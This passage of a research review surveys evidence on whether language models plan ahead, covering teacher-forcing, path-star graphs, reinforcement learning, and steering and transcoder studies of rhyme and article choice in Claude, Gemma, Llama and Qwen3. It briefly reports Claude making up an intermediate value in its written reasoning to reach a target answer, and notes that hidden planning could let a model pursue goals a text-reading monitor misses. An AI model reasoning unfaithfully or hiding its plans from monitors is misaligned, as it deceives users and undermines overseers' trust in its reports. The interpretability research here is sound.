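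Rofin and colleagues then tested whether features with a high $Q$ explain why probes can predict later tokens. As in the Future Lens experiments, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. They then measured how closely each feature matched the directions these maps used. This match correlated negatively with $Q$ at every distance, so the pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than the direct ones did. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

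The result is good evidence about how much look-ahead linear probes find on average in general text, but weaker evidence against planning. A feature for a class definition can affect dozens of later predictions without determining which token comes exactly four places later, so a map trained to predict the token at that distance would make little use of it. The map would also make little use of a feature that stores a planned word, because few texts call for one.

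### What a small gap leaves open

The myopia gap is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without preparation. If preparation lowers the loss by 3 at one token in a thousand, such as the last word of a rhyming line, it makes the correct word there twenty times as likely but adds only 0.003 to the gap. A small gap therefore shows that preparation is not needed on average, but the model may still prepare for some tokens.

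The gap also compares the best results of two kinds of training, so an ordinary model may reach its loss by preparing for later tokens even if a myopic model predicts equally well. The local bonus concerns a particular model, but it measures how much preparation worsens that model's next prediction. A model with spare capacity could prepare without making that prediction worse, and its bonus would be zero.

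The breadcrumbs hypothesis is also compatible with planning. If a model chooses a rhyme word in advance and uses it to select the words that lead up to it, the rhyme word helps predict the next token. Training can then reward the plan without any gradient from later positions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same point about chess, where considering the opponent's responses several moves ahead helps predict the next move in a game between good players. The hypothesis therefore excludes only preparation that doesn't help predict the next token. Backward planning does help, by definition, so neither a small gap nor the Gemma result is strong evidence against backward planning.

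### Why training on given text can discourage planning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher-forcing, a standard way of training models, can prevent them from learning to plan. Under teacher-forcing, a model predicting the tenth word of an answer is given the correct first nine words, even if it would have written different ones. This argument differs from the familiar complaint that small errors build up as a model writes. That complaint assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well, and Bachmann and Nagarajan show that it may not have.

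The example is a path-star graph, in which $d$ separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal, the end of one of the paths. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each node leads to only one new node. The simple solution is to trace the path back from the goal and write it in reverse.

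Teacher-forcing gives the model the correct path so far, so it can predict most of the answer more easily by finding the path's last node in the list of connections and copying the node that follows. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it predicts these later nodes almost perfectly, so they produce almost no gradient and no longer help it learn the real solution.

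Only the prediction of the first node can still train the model to trace the path backwards. If the path has $l$ steps and the model can try $|C|$ operations at each, it has to find one correct combination among $|C|^{\,l}$. Getting some of the operations right doesn't help, because the predicted node will still usually be wrong. Under certain assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

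The models fit 200,000 training graphs perfectly but solved only about $1/d$ of new ones, the same rate as choosing a path at random. This was true of transformers trained from scratch, of the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and of Mamba, which is not a transformer. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

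Models learned the task much better after a small change to the training that made them write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Another small change, hiding the correct answer tokens so that the models had to predict the whole path from the prompt, worked on some of the easier graphs, where the models learned the later nodes first, as if working back from the goal. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

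Newer training methods try to avoid the problem. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method that also trains the model to predict its own hidden states. It solved close to 100% of path-star graphs at every size tested. Three methods that predict several tokens did not succeed on all of them. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues say that predicting several tokens at once mostly captures short-range dependencies, and propose training models to predict summaries of the future text.

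Small models trained on next-token prediction found most of the paths in the network experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, so this training doesn't fail on every path-finding task. The path-star task is an extreme case, built so that every token but one has an easy shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that something similar happens with novels. An author may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict from earlier in the book. A model in training can predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory already on the page, so it may never learn that the author had to plan the backstory first.

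This argument is consistent with the account of gradients through attention. Training can reward a model for storing information that helps it predict later words in a given text. But those words are already fixed, so training never rewards the model for choosing a word because of what that word will allow it to write next. The 2023 post calls this kind of training "consequence-blind".

### Whether reinforcement learning restores the pressure

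In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers itself and is rewarded for good ones, so its early words affect the reward by changing what it writes later. In a forum post on experiments with Megan Kinniment, Murphy argues that this gives a model an incentive to anticipate later tokens, since this would help it write an answer that scores well overall. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason in writing through reinforcement learning. A commenter on the 2023 post similarly argues that o1's training is no longer consequence-blind, because the tokens it chooses become input for its later computation.

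The experiment in Murphy's post was inconclusive. Older OpenAI models had to choose at random between option A, a toxic statement, and option B, a harmless one. Three of the four fine-tuned models favoured the label of the harmless option, while the original models showed almost no preference. The fine-tuned models might have been anticipating the text that would follow the label, but a model that predicts only the next token could also avoid "A" because the letter appears next to toxic text in the prompt. Most of the fine-tuned models had also learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning.

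The mathematics gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always helps. In a simple form called policy gradient, the loss for an answer $w_1, \dots, w_n$ with reward $R$ is

$$-R \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt},\, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Reinforcement learning gives every token, including the first, credit for the final result. But Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, show that if the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this is the same as next-token training on the model's own correct answers. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to exploration, which lets the model discover correct answers that were missing from its training data. In their experiments, a one-block transformer had to find paths through a fixed network, where there were new paths to discover.

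Reinforcement learning has little to discover on a path-star graph. A model that guesses the first node will sometimes be right, but its correct answers look just like the original training examples and allow the same shortcut. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, tested whether reinforcement learning could remove the shortcut. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and a related method called RPO never beat the $1/d$ accuracy of guessing. Their own method, Q♯, came close to perfect accuracy. It trains a separate function to estimate the reward that each possible next token will lead to, and uses the estimates to guide the model's choices. The model's own weights don't change, so the look-ahead happens in the added function.

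In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers were trained to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of ones. They did better when next-token prediction was followed by reinforcement learning than with next-token prediction alone. This doesn't necessarily mean they did more hidden planning, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write out more intermediate steps.

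Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, using programming tasks that the tuned model could solve. The base model also solved the tasks on which the tuned model showed no sign of planning, but did worse on those where the tuned model planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning improved an ability that next-token training had already produced. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the tuning. Measuring one model's local myopia bonus before and after reinforcement learning would test that effect more directly, though it would still miss any preparation that doesn't worsen the model's prediction of the next token.

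## The view that models choose a later word and write towards it

Rhymed verse is useful for studying planning because a reader can tell in advance where the rhyme must fall and roughly which words could go there, though the words just before it rarely determine the choice. A model could improvise the line, adding one plausible word after another and choosing a rhyme only at the end, when perhaps no rhyming word makes sense. Or it could choose the rhyme before starting the line and pick the other words to lead up to it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, often chooses the rhyme first, although they had expected to find that it improvised.

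### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents something about a later word, such as its sound, at an earlier position. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between. Planning counts as successful in the paper if the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

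Evidence for only one stage could be explained by something simpler than a plan. A model might store "rabbit" from the start of the line and put it at the end whether or not it fits, without changing the words before it. The stored word would then be only a reminder. Or the words of the line might lead naturally to "rabbit" without the model having stored it, as in a line about a carrot and a hungry creature. An experimenter therefore has to change the representation and check whether both the final word and the words before it change.

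### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers have to find a representation of "rabbit" before they can change it. Single neurons are little help because most respond to many unrelated things. The Anthropic team instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, a stand-in for the model's feed-forward steps. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has to imitate a computation by producing a feed-forward step's output from its input. The team's transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, and roughly a hundred are active at any one token. Some features represent a particular word or a rhyming sound.

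Write $r^{l}$ for the residual stream that enters the feed-forward step of block $l$, and $y^{l}$ for the output of that step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute the feature activations $a^{l}$ and the imitation $\hat y^{l}$ as

$$a^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, r^{l}\right), \qquad \hat y^{l} = \sum_{m=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to l}\, a^{m}$$

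JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum makes the transcoder cross-layer, because a feature takes its input from the stream at one block but can contribute to the output of that block's feed-forward step and every later one. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^{l}$ and $y^{l}$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

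An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which others and to the output word. So that these contributions can be summed, the researchers hold the attention weights and the normalisation scaling at their values from the actual forward pass. Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce enters the graph as an unexplained error term. With all this fixed, each feature's input is a sum over earlier features, each contributing its activation times a fixed weight. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software keeps only the most influential ones, and a researcher groups features with related meanings by hand.

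The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers turn features up or down inside Claude and see what it writes.

### The carrot couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

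When the researchers traced "rabbit" backwards through the graph, they found an important group of features on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for words that could end the second line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features on the line break then fed into features at the end of the second line that make Claude output the word.

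The researchers next changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line in "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also tried to force an unrelated ending by suppressing both candidates and injecting a feature for "green", which they had found in a separate poem, at each token in turn. This had an effect only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so there was little to suppress at other tokens. The "green" injection is more informative, because it had an effect from only one position even though later tokens can attend to any earlier one.

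In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. One poem opens "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Claude normally followed this with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with the first, but each includes a setting that suits its ending, a meadow or a path. Other lines fit their endings less well, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. One line with "rabbit" injected ends in "hare", so the injected feature seems to convey a meaning as well as a word.

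The 70% figure measures how readily Claude adopts a word that someone else has inserted, not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed these features, or Claude may have improvised.

The evidence for backward planning starts with a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are typically active before a comparison. "Like a" is a convenient way to link hunger to a rabbit. Without the "rabbit" features, Claude dropped the comparison and wrote a phrase that suits "habit". So the candidate word on the line break affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

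Lindsey and colleagues argue that this is more than a model predicting its own output, because Claude represented several possible endings and steering it towards one of them changed how it wrote the line. They also report cases outside poetry where Claude worked backward. In one, it started from a target answer to a problem and made up an intermediate value in its written reasoning that would lead to that answer.

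### How one token affects the whole line

The "rabbit" features are active on only one token, the line break, but they can influence the whole next line through the cache. Attention heads in later blocks can read the information from the line break when Claude is about to write "like", and again at each later word, even though "rabbit" is not yet in the text.

Suppressing "rabbit" at that one position can therefore affect every token of the new line. In the pruned graphs, earlier positions usually contain features only from lower blocks. This fits the rule that later tokens can read a result only in blocks above the one that computed it.

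### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given. It can show that "rabbit" reached the end of the line from the line break, but not why the heads attended to the line break. In some cases, the reason for the attention is what most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Claude answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer.

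Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, called this the core remaining problem in understanding attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, then found a way to address it. The score that a head gives a position, before the softmax, is a product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at the query position is a sum of features $u_a$ with strengths $\alpha_a$, and the stream at the key position is a sum of features $u_b$ with strengths $\beta_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

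$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \alpha_a \beta_b \left(W_Q u_a\right)\cdot\left(W_K u_b\right)$$

This leaves out the position rotation and whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to a position. In the multiple-choice question, a feature for "correct answer" on the right option was a large part of why the head attended there, and moving it to another option could change Claude's choice. The method explains each position's score but doesn't automatically explain why one position got more attention than the others. Kamath and colleagues did not apply it to the couplet, so nobody has yet explained in this way why Claude's heads attend to the line break when it chooses "like".

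The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. In a smaller test model, replacing all the feed-forward steps with the best transcoder preserved the most likely next token in only half of the test cases. Adding the error terms makes a graph match the model's output exactly on the prompt it was built for, but the two may still reach that output in different ways. The changes to Claude's lines are therefore better evidence than the graph. Even these are hard to repeat elsewhere, because the model and its transcoder are proprietary and, as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, the study gives no figure for the steering strength.

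### The same couplet in a newer Claude

In May 2026, Anthropic tested the carrot example again with Claude Opus 4.6 and a different tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break.

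When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also replaced the carrot, so it may have changed the model's representation of the poem's subject as well as the ending.

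A more precise test is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, doing this at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan consistently produced "mouse". In Opus 4.6 it changed nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter more at another layer, extend over several tokens, or be only partly preserved in the rebuilt activation. The Haiku result is good evidence for the original study's finding because it comes from an independent way of reading activations. The evidence for a plan at one position in Opus is weaker.

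### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues wanted a test that others could repeat without training a transcoder, which takes days of computing even for a modest model. They ran it on 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyme families such as *-ing* and *-ight*. For each family, the researchers computed steering vectors from 85 lines and tested them on the other 20.

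To steer from *-ing* to *-ight*, they averaged the activations at one block and position over the training lines of each family and took

$$s = 1.5\left(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

They added this vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line as usual, 50 times for each test line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the block and position where steering worked best, so the results show what is possible at a good site but are weak evidence of how well steering works at a typical one.

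In nearly all the models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without steering. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. In a variant that used sparse autoencoder features, Gemma 2 9B was given a first line ending in "weep", which it normally rhymed with "keep". After the researchers added the difference between a feature for *-ight* and one for *-eep* at the line break, the model ended the second line in an *-ight* word in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

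The evidence so far concerns only the last word. To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every ..." originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model had written the line towards that rhyme, the remaining words should make an *-ick* word more likely than in lines written for other rhymes.

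All 23 models restored the right rhyme family more often than chance. They recovered the target family from lines written under steering about as often as they recovered the original family from ordinary lines. Steering had therefore changed the earlier words in a way that suited the new rhyme. Some of this effect could come from subject matter, because first lines that end in "night" or "light" may also share imagery, which the steering vector would include. The researchers reduced this risk by replacing training sets in which one ending word was too common.

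### From "true joy will sing" to "a golden light"

Given the first line of a couplet, "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards the rhyme *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The two lines share their first two words and differ after "above". Without steering, the score for "where" was 14.5 higher than the score for "bathed", which made "where" about two million times as likely. With steering at the line break in block 27, "bathed" scored 3.4 higher than "where", which made it about 30 times as likely. "Bathed" doesn't rhyme with "light", but it helps set up the rhyme because "light" naturally follows "bathed in a golden", and the model chose it four words before the rhyme.

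Maar and colleagues also identified much of the mechanism. Two attention heads, in blocks 30 and 31, attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break from every token of the second line. This has little effect on the output except at certain tokens, usually towards the end of the line. When the researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of just these two heads with those from the steered run, they recovered 93% of the change in scores for the "wing" couplet and between 59% and 89% for three others. The feed-forward steps in blocks 30 to 39 then turn the information from these heads into particular words.

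### A noun that decides its article

In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so a model that writes "an elephant" needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. Maar and colleagues used this to test planning outside poetry, with 20 pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". They steered the models with a vector that points towards "heart", applied at the end of a question whose answer is "an eye". In all 23 models, this made "heart" more common as an answer and shifted the article from "an" towards "a".

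On questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering made the model give the target noun only a fraction as often as it normally did. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer. The noun comes right after the article, so the test shows planning only one word ahead.

A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B put a verb before the answer. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the reply began "Now there", which the model normally completes with "are 3". Steering towards 1 made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and then "1" in 58%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the reply themselves instead of steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone therefore doesn't explain the changed answer, and for this question the steering vector must have carried something about the number.

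The effect was much weaker over the whole set, where steering from 3 to 1 changed the number in 9% of cases. Steering from 1 to 3 changed the verb from "is" to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number, so steering can change the verb without leading the model to a new answer.

From the two tasks, Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning, which happens in activations rather than in written text, is a universal mechanism in language models with at least one billion parameters. They found it weaker in small models and stronger in instruction-tuned ones. Their evidence for universality comes from four model families and two kinds of task, both with endings that are easy to anticipate.

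### Whether steering changes a plan or a cue

The main doubt about this conclusion is that adding an *-ight* vector at "wing", the last word of the first line, may simply make the model treat that line as if it ended in "light". The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so changing "wing" to "light" in the text would also produce a second line that ends in *-ight* and leads up to it, and this would not prove that the model had stored a plan. Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower blocks, whereas steering on the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

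The regeneration test removes part of this doubt. If the words before the rhyme change to suit it, the model must be using information about the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. The test doesn't show whether the model has already chosen an ending or keeps referring back to the old rhyme word and works out what to do as it goes. A later section covers experiments that try to distinguish these possibilities. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site only if swapping its activation redirects the rhyme.

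Activity on the line break is better evidence for a plan because a line break has no sound of its own. In Gemma 2 9B, the *-ight* feature is active on *-ight* words and also on the line break after the first line of a couplet. It is not active on the line break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active on line breaks like this, and steering at the line break doesn't work in that model either. Still, the line break in Gemma could hold a copy of the sound of the first line's last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word alone or the line break alone in Gemma 3 27B, the model still rhymed well. It failed only when they blocked both, so either position can apparently supply the rhyme.

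A model's choice of a particular word is harder to explain as a copied cue, because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme equally well with "grab it". The Claude study has this advantage because it replaced one candidate word with another. Maar and colleagues tried something similar with "light" and "night" after a line ending in "tight". They could shift a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than they could shift the probability of a whole rhyme family. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

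Jacopin tested open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts and did not redirect the rhyme. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that make a model output a word immediately, so this experiment could miss a plan stored in another form. But swapping the entire activation at the line break, which doesn't depend on selecting features, also had almost no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin interprets these results as limiting where the Claude result applies, not as refuting it.

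Jacopin also objects to comparing models by applying a steering vector with a fixed multiplier, because the vector's length varies from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The vector's effect also depends on the size of the activations it is added to, which differs between models, so a comparison of planning ability across 23 models should account for both. Hanna and Ameisen's results challenge the claim of universality more directly. They found that the larger Qwen3 models choose a rhyme ahead of time but show little sign of strong backward planning.

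## The view that planning is short-range and grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen think that language models plan, but they require stricter evidence than most earlier work provided. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, this shows forward planning. Backward planning would require the representation to make the model write "is" as well, which is unlikely because "is" comes next whatever the capital is called. By this standard, open models with up to 14 billion parameters do plan, but seldom more than a word or a short phrase ahead, and larger models do it better. This matters for safety because a model that plans without writing anything down could work towards a goal that a monitor reading its text would miss.

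### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The simplest case is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", whose natural completion is "an accountant". Since "a" is far more common than "an", a model that picked the article without using the upcoming noun would be right most often if it always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 prompts of this kind about professions and objects, and put a completed example before each to show the format. They also tested number agreement in English and gender agreement in Spanish.

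| Choice | Example prompt | Continuation | Prompts | Success on the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 458 | "An": never at the two smallest sizes, above 0.8 at 14B |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 | "Is": mostly missed below 8B, perfect from 8B |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo | 411 | "La": improves with size, never above 0.6 |

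They ran these prompts on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They added the 32-billion-parameter model for tests that needed only its output. Always writing "a" would be right on 77% of the first set, so they report recall, which is how often a model chose a form when the prompt required it. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models scored zero, the 14B model scored above 0.8, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

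To check whether the small models had failed to work out the answer, Hanna and Ameisen wrote the wrong verb into the reply and let the model continue. The small models still gave the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not influence their choice of verb. The 14B and 32B models gave the right number much less often after a wrong verb, and after "is" they tended to write "1" even when the answer was larger.

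### Removing and amplifying the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look inside the models, as the Claude study had. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at the last word of the prompt, and they feed into features that promote "an". The researchers then used a program to search every prompt for similar planning features. These had to be active at the last token and either promote the planned word or have it in at least five of the ten texts that activated them most.

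They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the correct article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On prompts that needed "an", zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs information about the noun mainly to choose "an". Removing random active features occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

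The interventions also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which often got "an" wrong. Many planning features were active when these models succeeded, and far fewer when they failed. The two smallest models had few such features whether they succeeded or failed, while the 14B model had many either way. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the connection from noun to article already, but don't always activate the noun strongly enough to use it.

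The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, because their vectors resemble the output vector for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks every indirect effect. Setting the planning features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an". An earlier blog post, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, identified one neuron in GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting "an", but could not fully explain how the model determines when to activate it.

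On the Spanish task, the same interventions had almost no effect because the models had few planning features to change. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is too weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Whether "an accountant" is a single unit

A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word that takes several tokens. Writing "an" would then start that word rather than prepare for another. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose the verb in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase that a model is much less likely to store as a unit.

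They also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, they suppressed one sentence's planning features and amplified another's. The weakest model then produced the second sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the best model did in 52%. Blocking indirect effects cut these rates by about half, so part of the influence is direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

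Invented words answer the objection better, because a model can't have stored a phrase containing a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested three models with one to three billion parameters. They found a direction in the lookup-table vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. It also correctly classified nearly all words with misleading spellings, such as "hour" and "university". They then made vectors for 500 invented words, placed each word in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", and asked for a translation. Moving a word's vector along this one direction, from the consonant end to the vowel end, shifted all three models from "a" towards "an".

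In that test the noun was in the prompt, so the models only had to retrieve it. Kim and Lee also used Wikipedia sentences in which the noun had not yet appeared. The top five predictions of a linear map applied to the activation just before the article included the coming word about 90% of the time in the best late blocks. Changing the activation along the matching direction flipped the choice between "a" and "an" 84% to 90% of the time at each model's best block.

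All three models are smaller than the size at which Qwen3 became reliable. But Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their results show how a small model correctly arrives at "an" but don't measure how often it does. A model with one billion parameters can evidently base its article on a prediction of the noun, so the smallest Qwen3 models may have failed as much because of the prompts or the model family as because of their size.

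### Rhyme in the Qwen3 models

In all the agreement tasks, the planned word comes almost immediately. To test longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines for couplets on 43 topics, then had each model add a second line. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees", the 4B model wrote "Singing the hush of a summer breeze", and the 0.6B model wrote a line ending in "edge".

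They then traced how the models produced the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models show little sign of preparing the rhyme when they begin the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to this stage of a line of verse become active. These features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending, and to carry the rhyming sound forward. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the sound of "stayed" enters the second line only when that line is well under way.

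Changing these features had the expected effects in all but the smallest model. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the near-the-end features early in the second line, the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets the models had originally rhymed every time. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had the same effect, although the text remained fluent.

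Hanna and Ameisen next tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, or 60% if shared vowels count as rhymes. This is a sizeable effect, since the 14B model normally rhymed only 60% of the time, and they count it as forward planning.

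Steering also changed the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines diverged from the original sooner than lines sampled at random without steering. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word off both the steered and original lines and had the model finish each while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there, but it succeeded about equally often with both. When they turned the steering off, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the changed words had not committed them to the new one.

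Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with their regeneration test, which removes both the first line and the steering. Hanna and Ameisen left both in place. Either one can lead the model to rhyme regardless of the words in between, so slight preparation is hard to detect when they are present. The two results are compatible if the model adjusts the second line slightly to suit its rhyme without building the whole line around it. Even in the stricter test, results for the 8B and 14B models shifted slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts.

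### Short phrases in prose

Some couplets from the 14B model worked differently. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was already active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call such features "say X" features and suspect they help the model prepare for a word a few tokens away.

To test this, they amplified the features while the models continued the openings of simple children's stories, which didn't need to rhyme. One story that had continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it" now continued "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the words before the target word do fit it.

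Even in the 14B model, only 10% of outputs met all three conditions for planning: they contained the target word, made sense up to that point, and had earlier words that changed to fit the target. Larger models included the word and adapted the earlier words more often, but their outputs were no more coherent. If the steering was too strong, the model inserted the word where it didn't belong or wrote nothing else.

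The objection about stored units is stronger here than it was for "an accountant", because "in the night" and "American dream" are set phrases. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that the models may plan for a word by promoting familiar phrases that end in it, though they say their uncertainty is rather high. They found such features in only a small minority of couplets.

### Planning in a two-billion-parameter model's code

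Researchers can also look for planning in programs, because an early choice of method can determine a symbol many tokens later. Nainani and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, using two criteria for planning. A feature must promote a later token, and suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature matters only just before the model writes the token.

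Testing every feature at every position would take about four million trials per prompt, so the researchers first isolated a set of features that accounts for most of the model's next prediction. They then grouped the features that promote the same later token and tested each group together. They drew no conclusion if the later token was already in the prompt or if suppressing the features turned the output into nonsense.

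The first test used the carrot couplet from the Claude study. Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so Gemma appears to have improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead.

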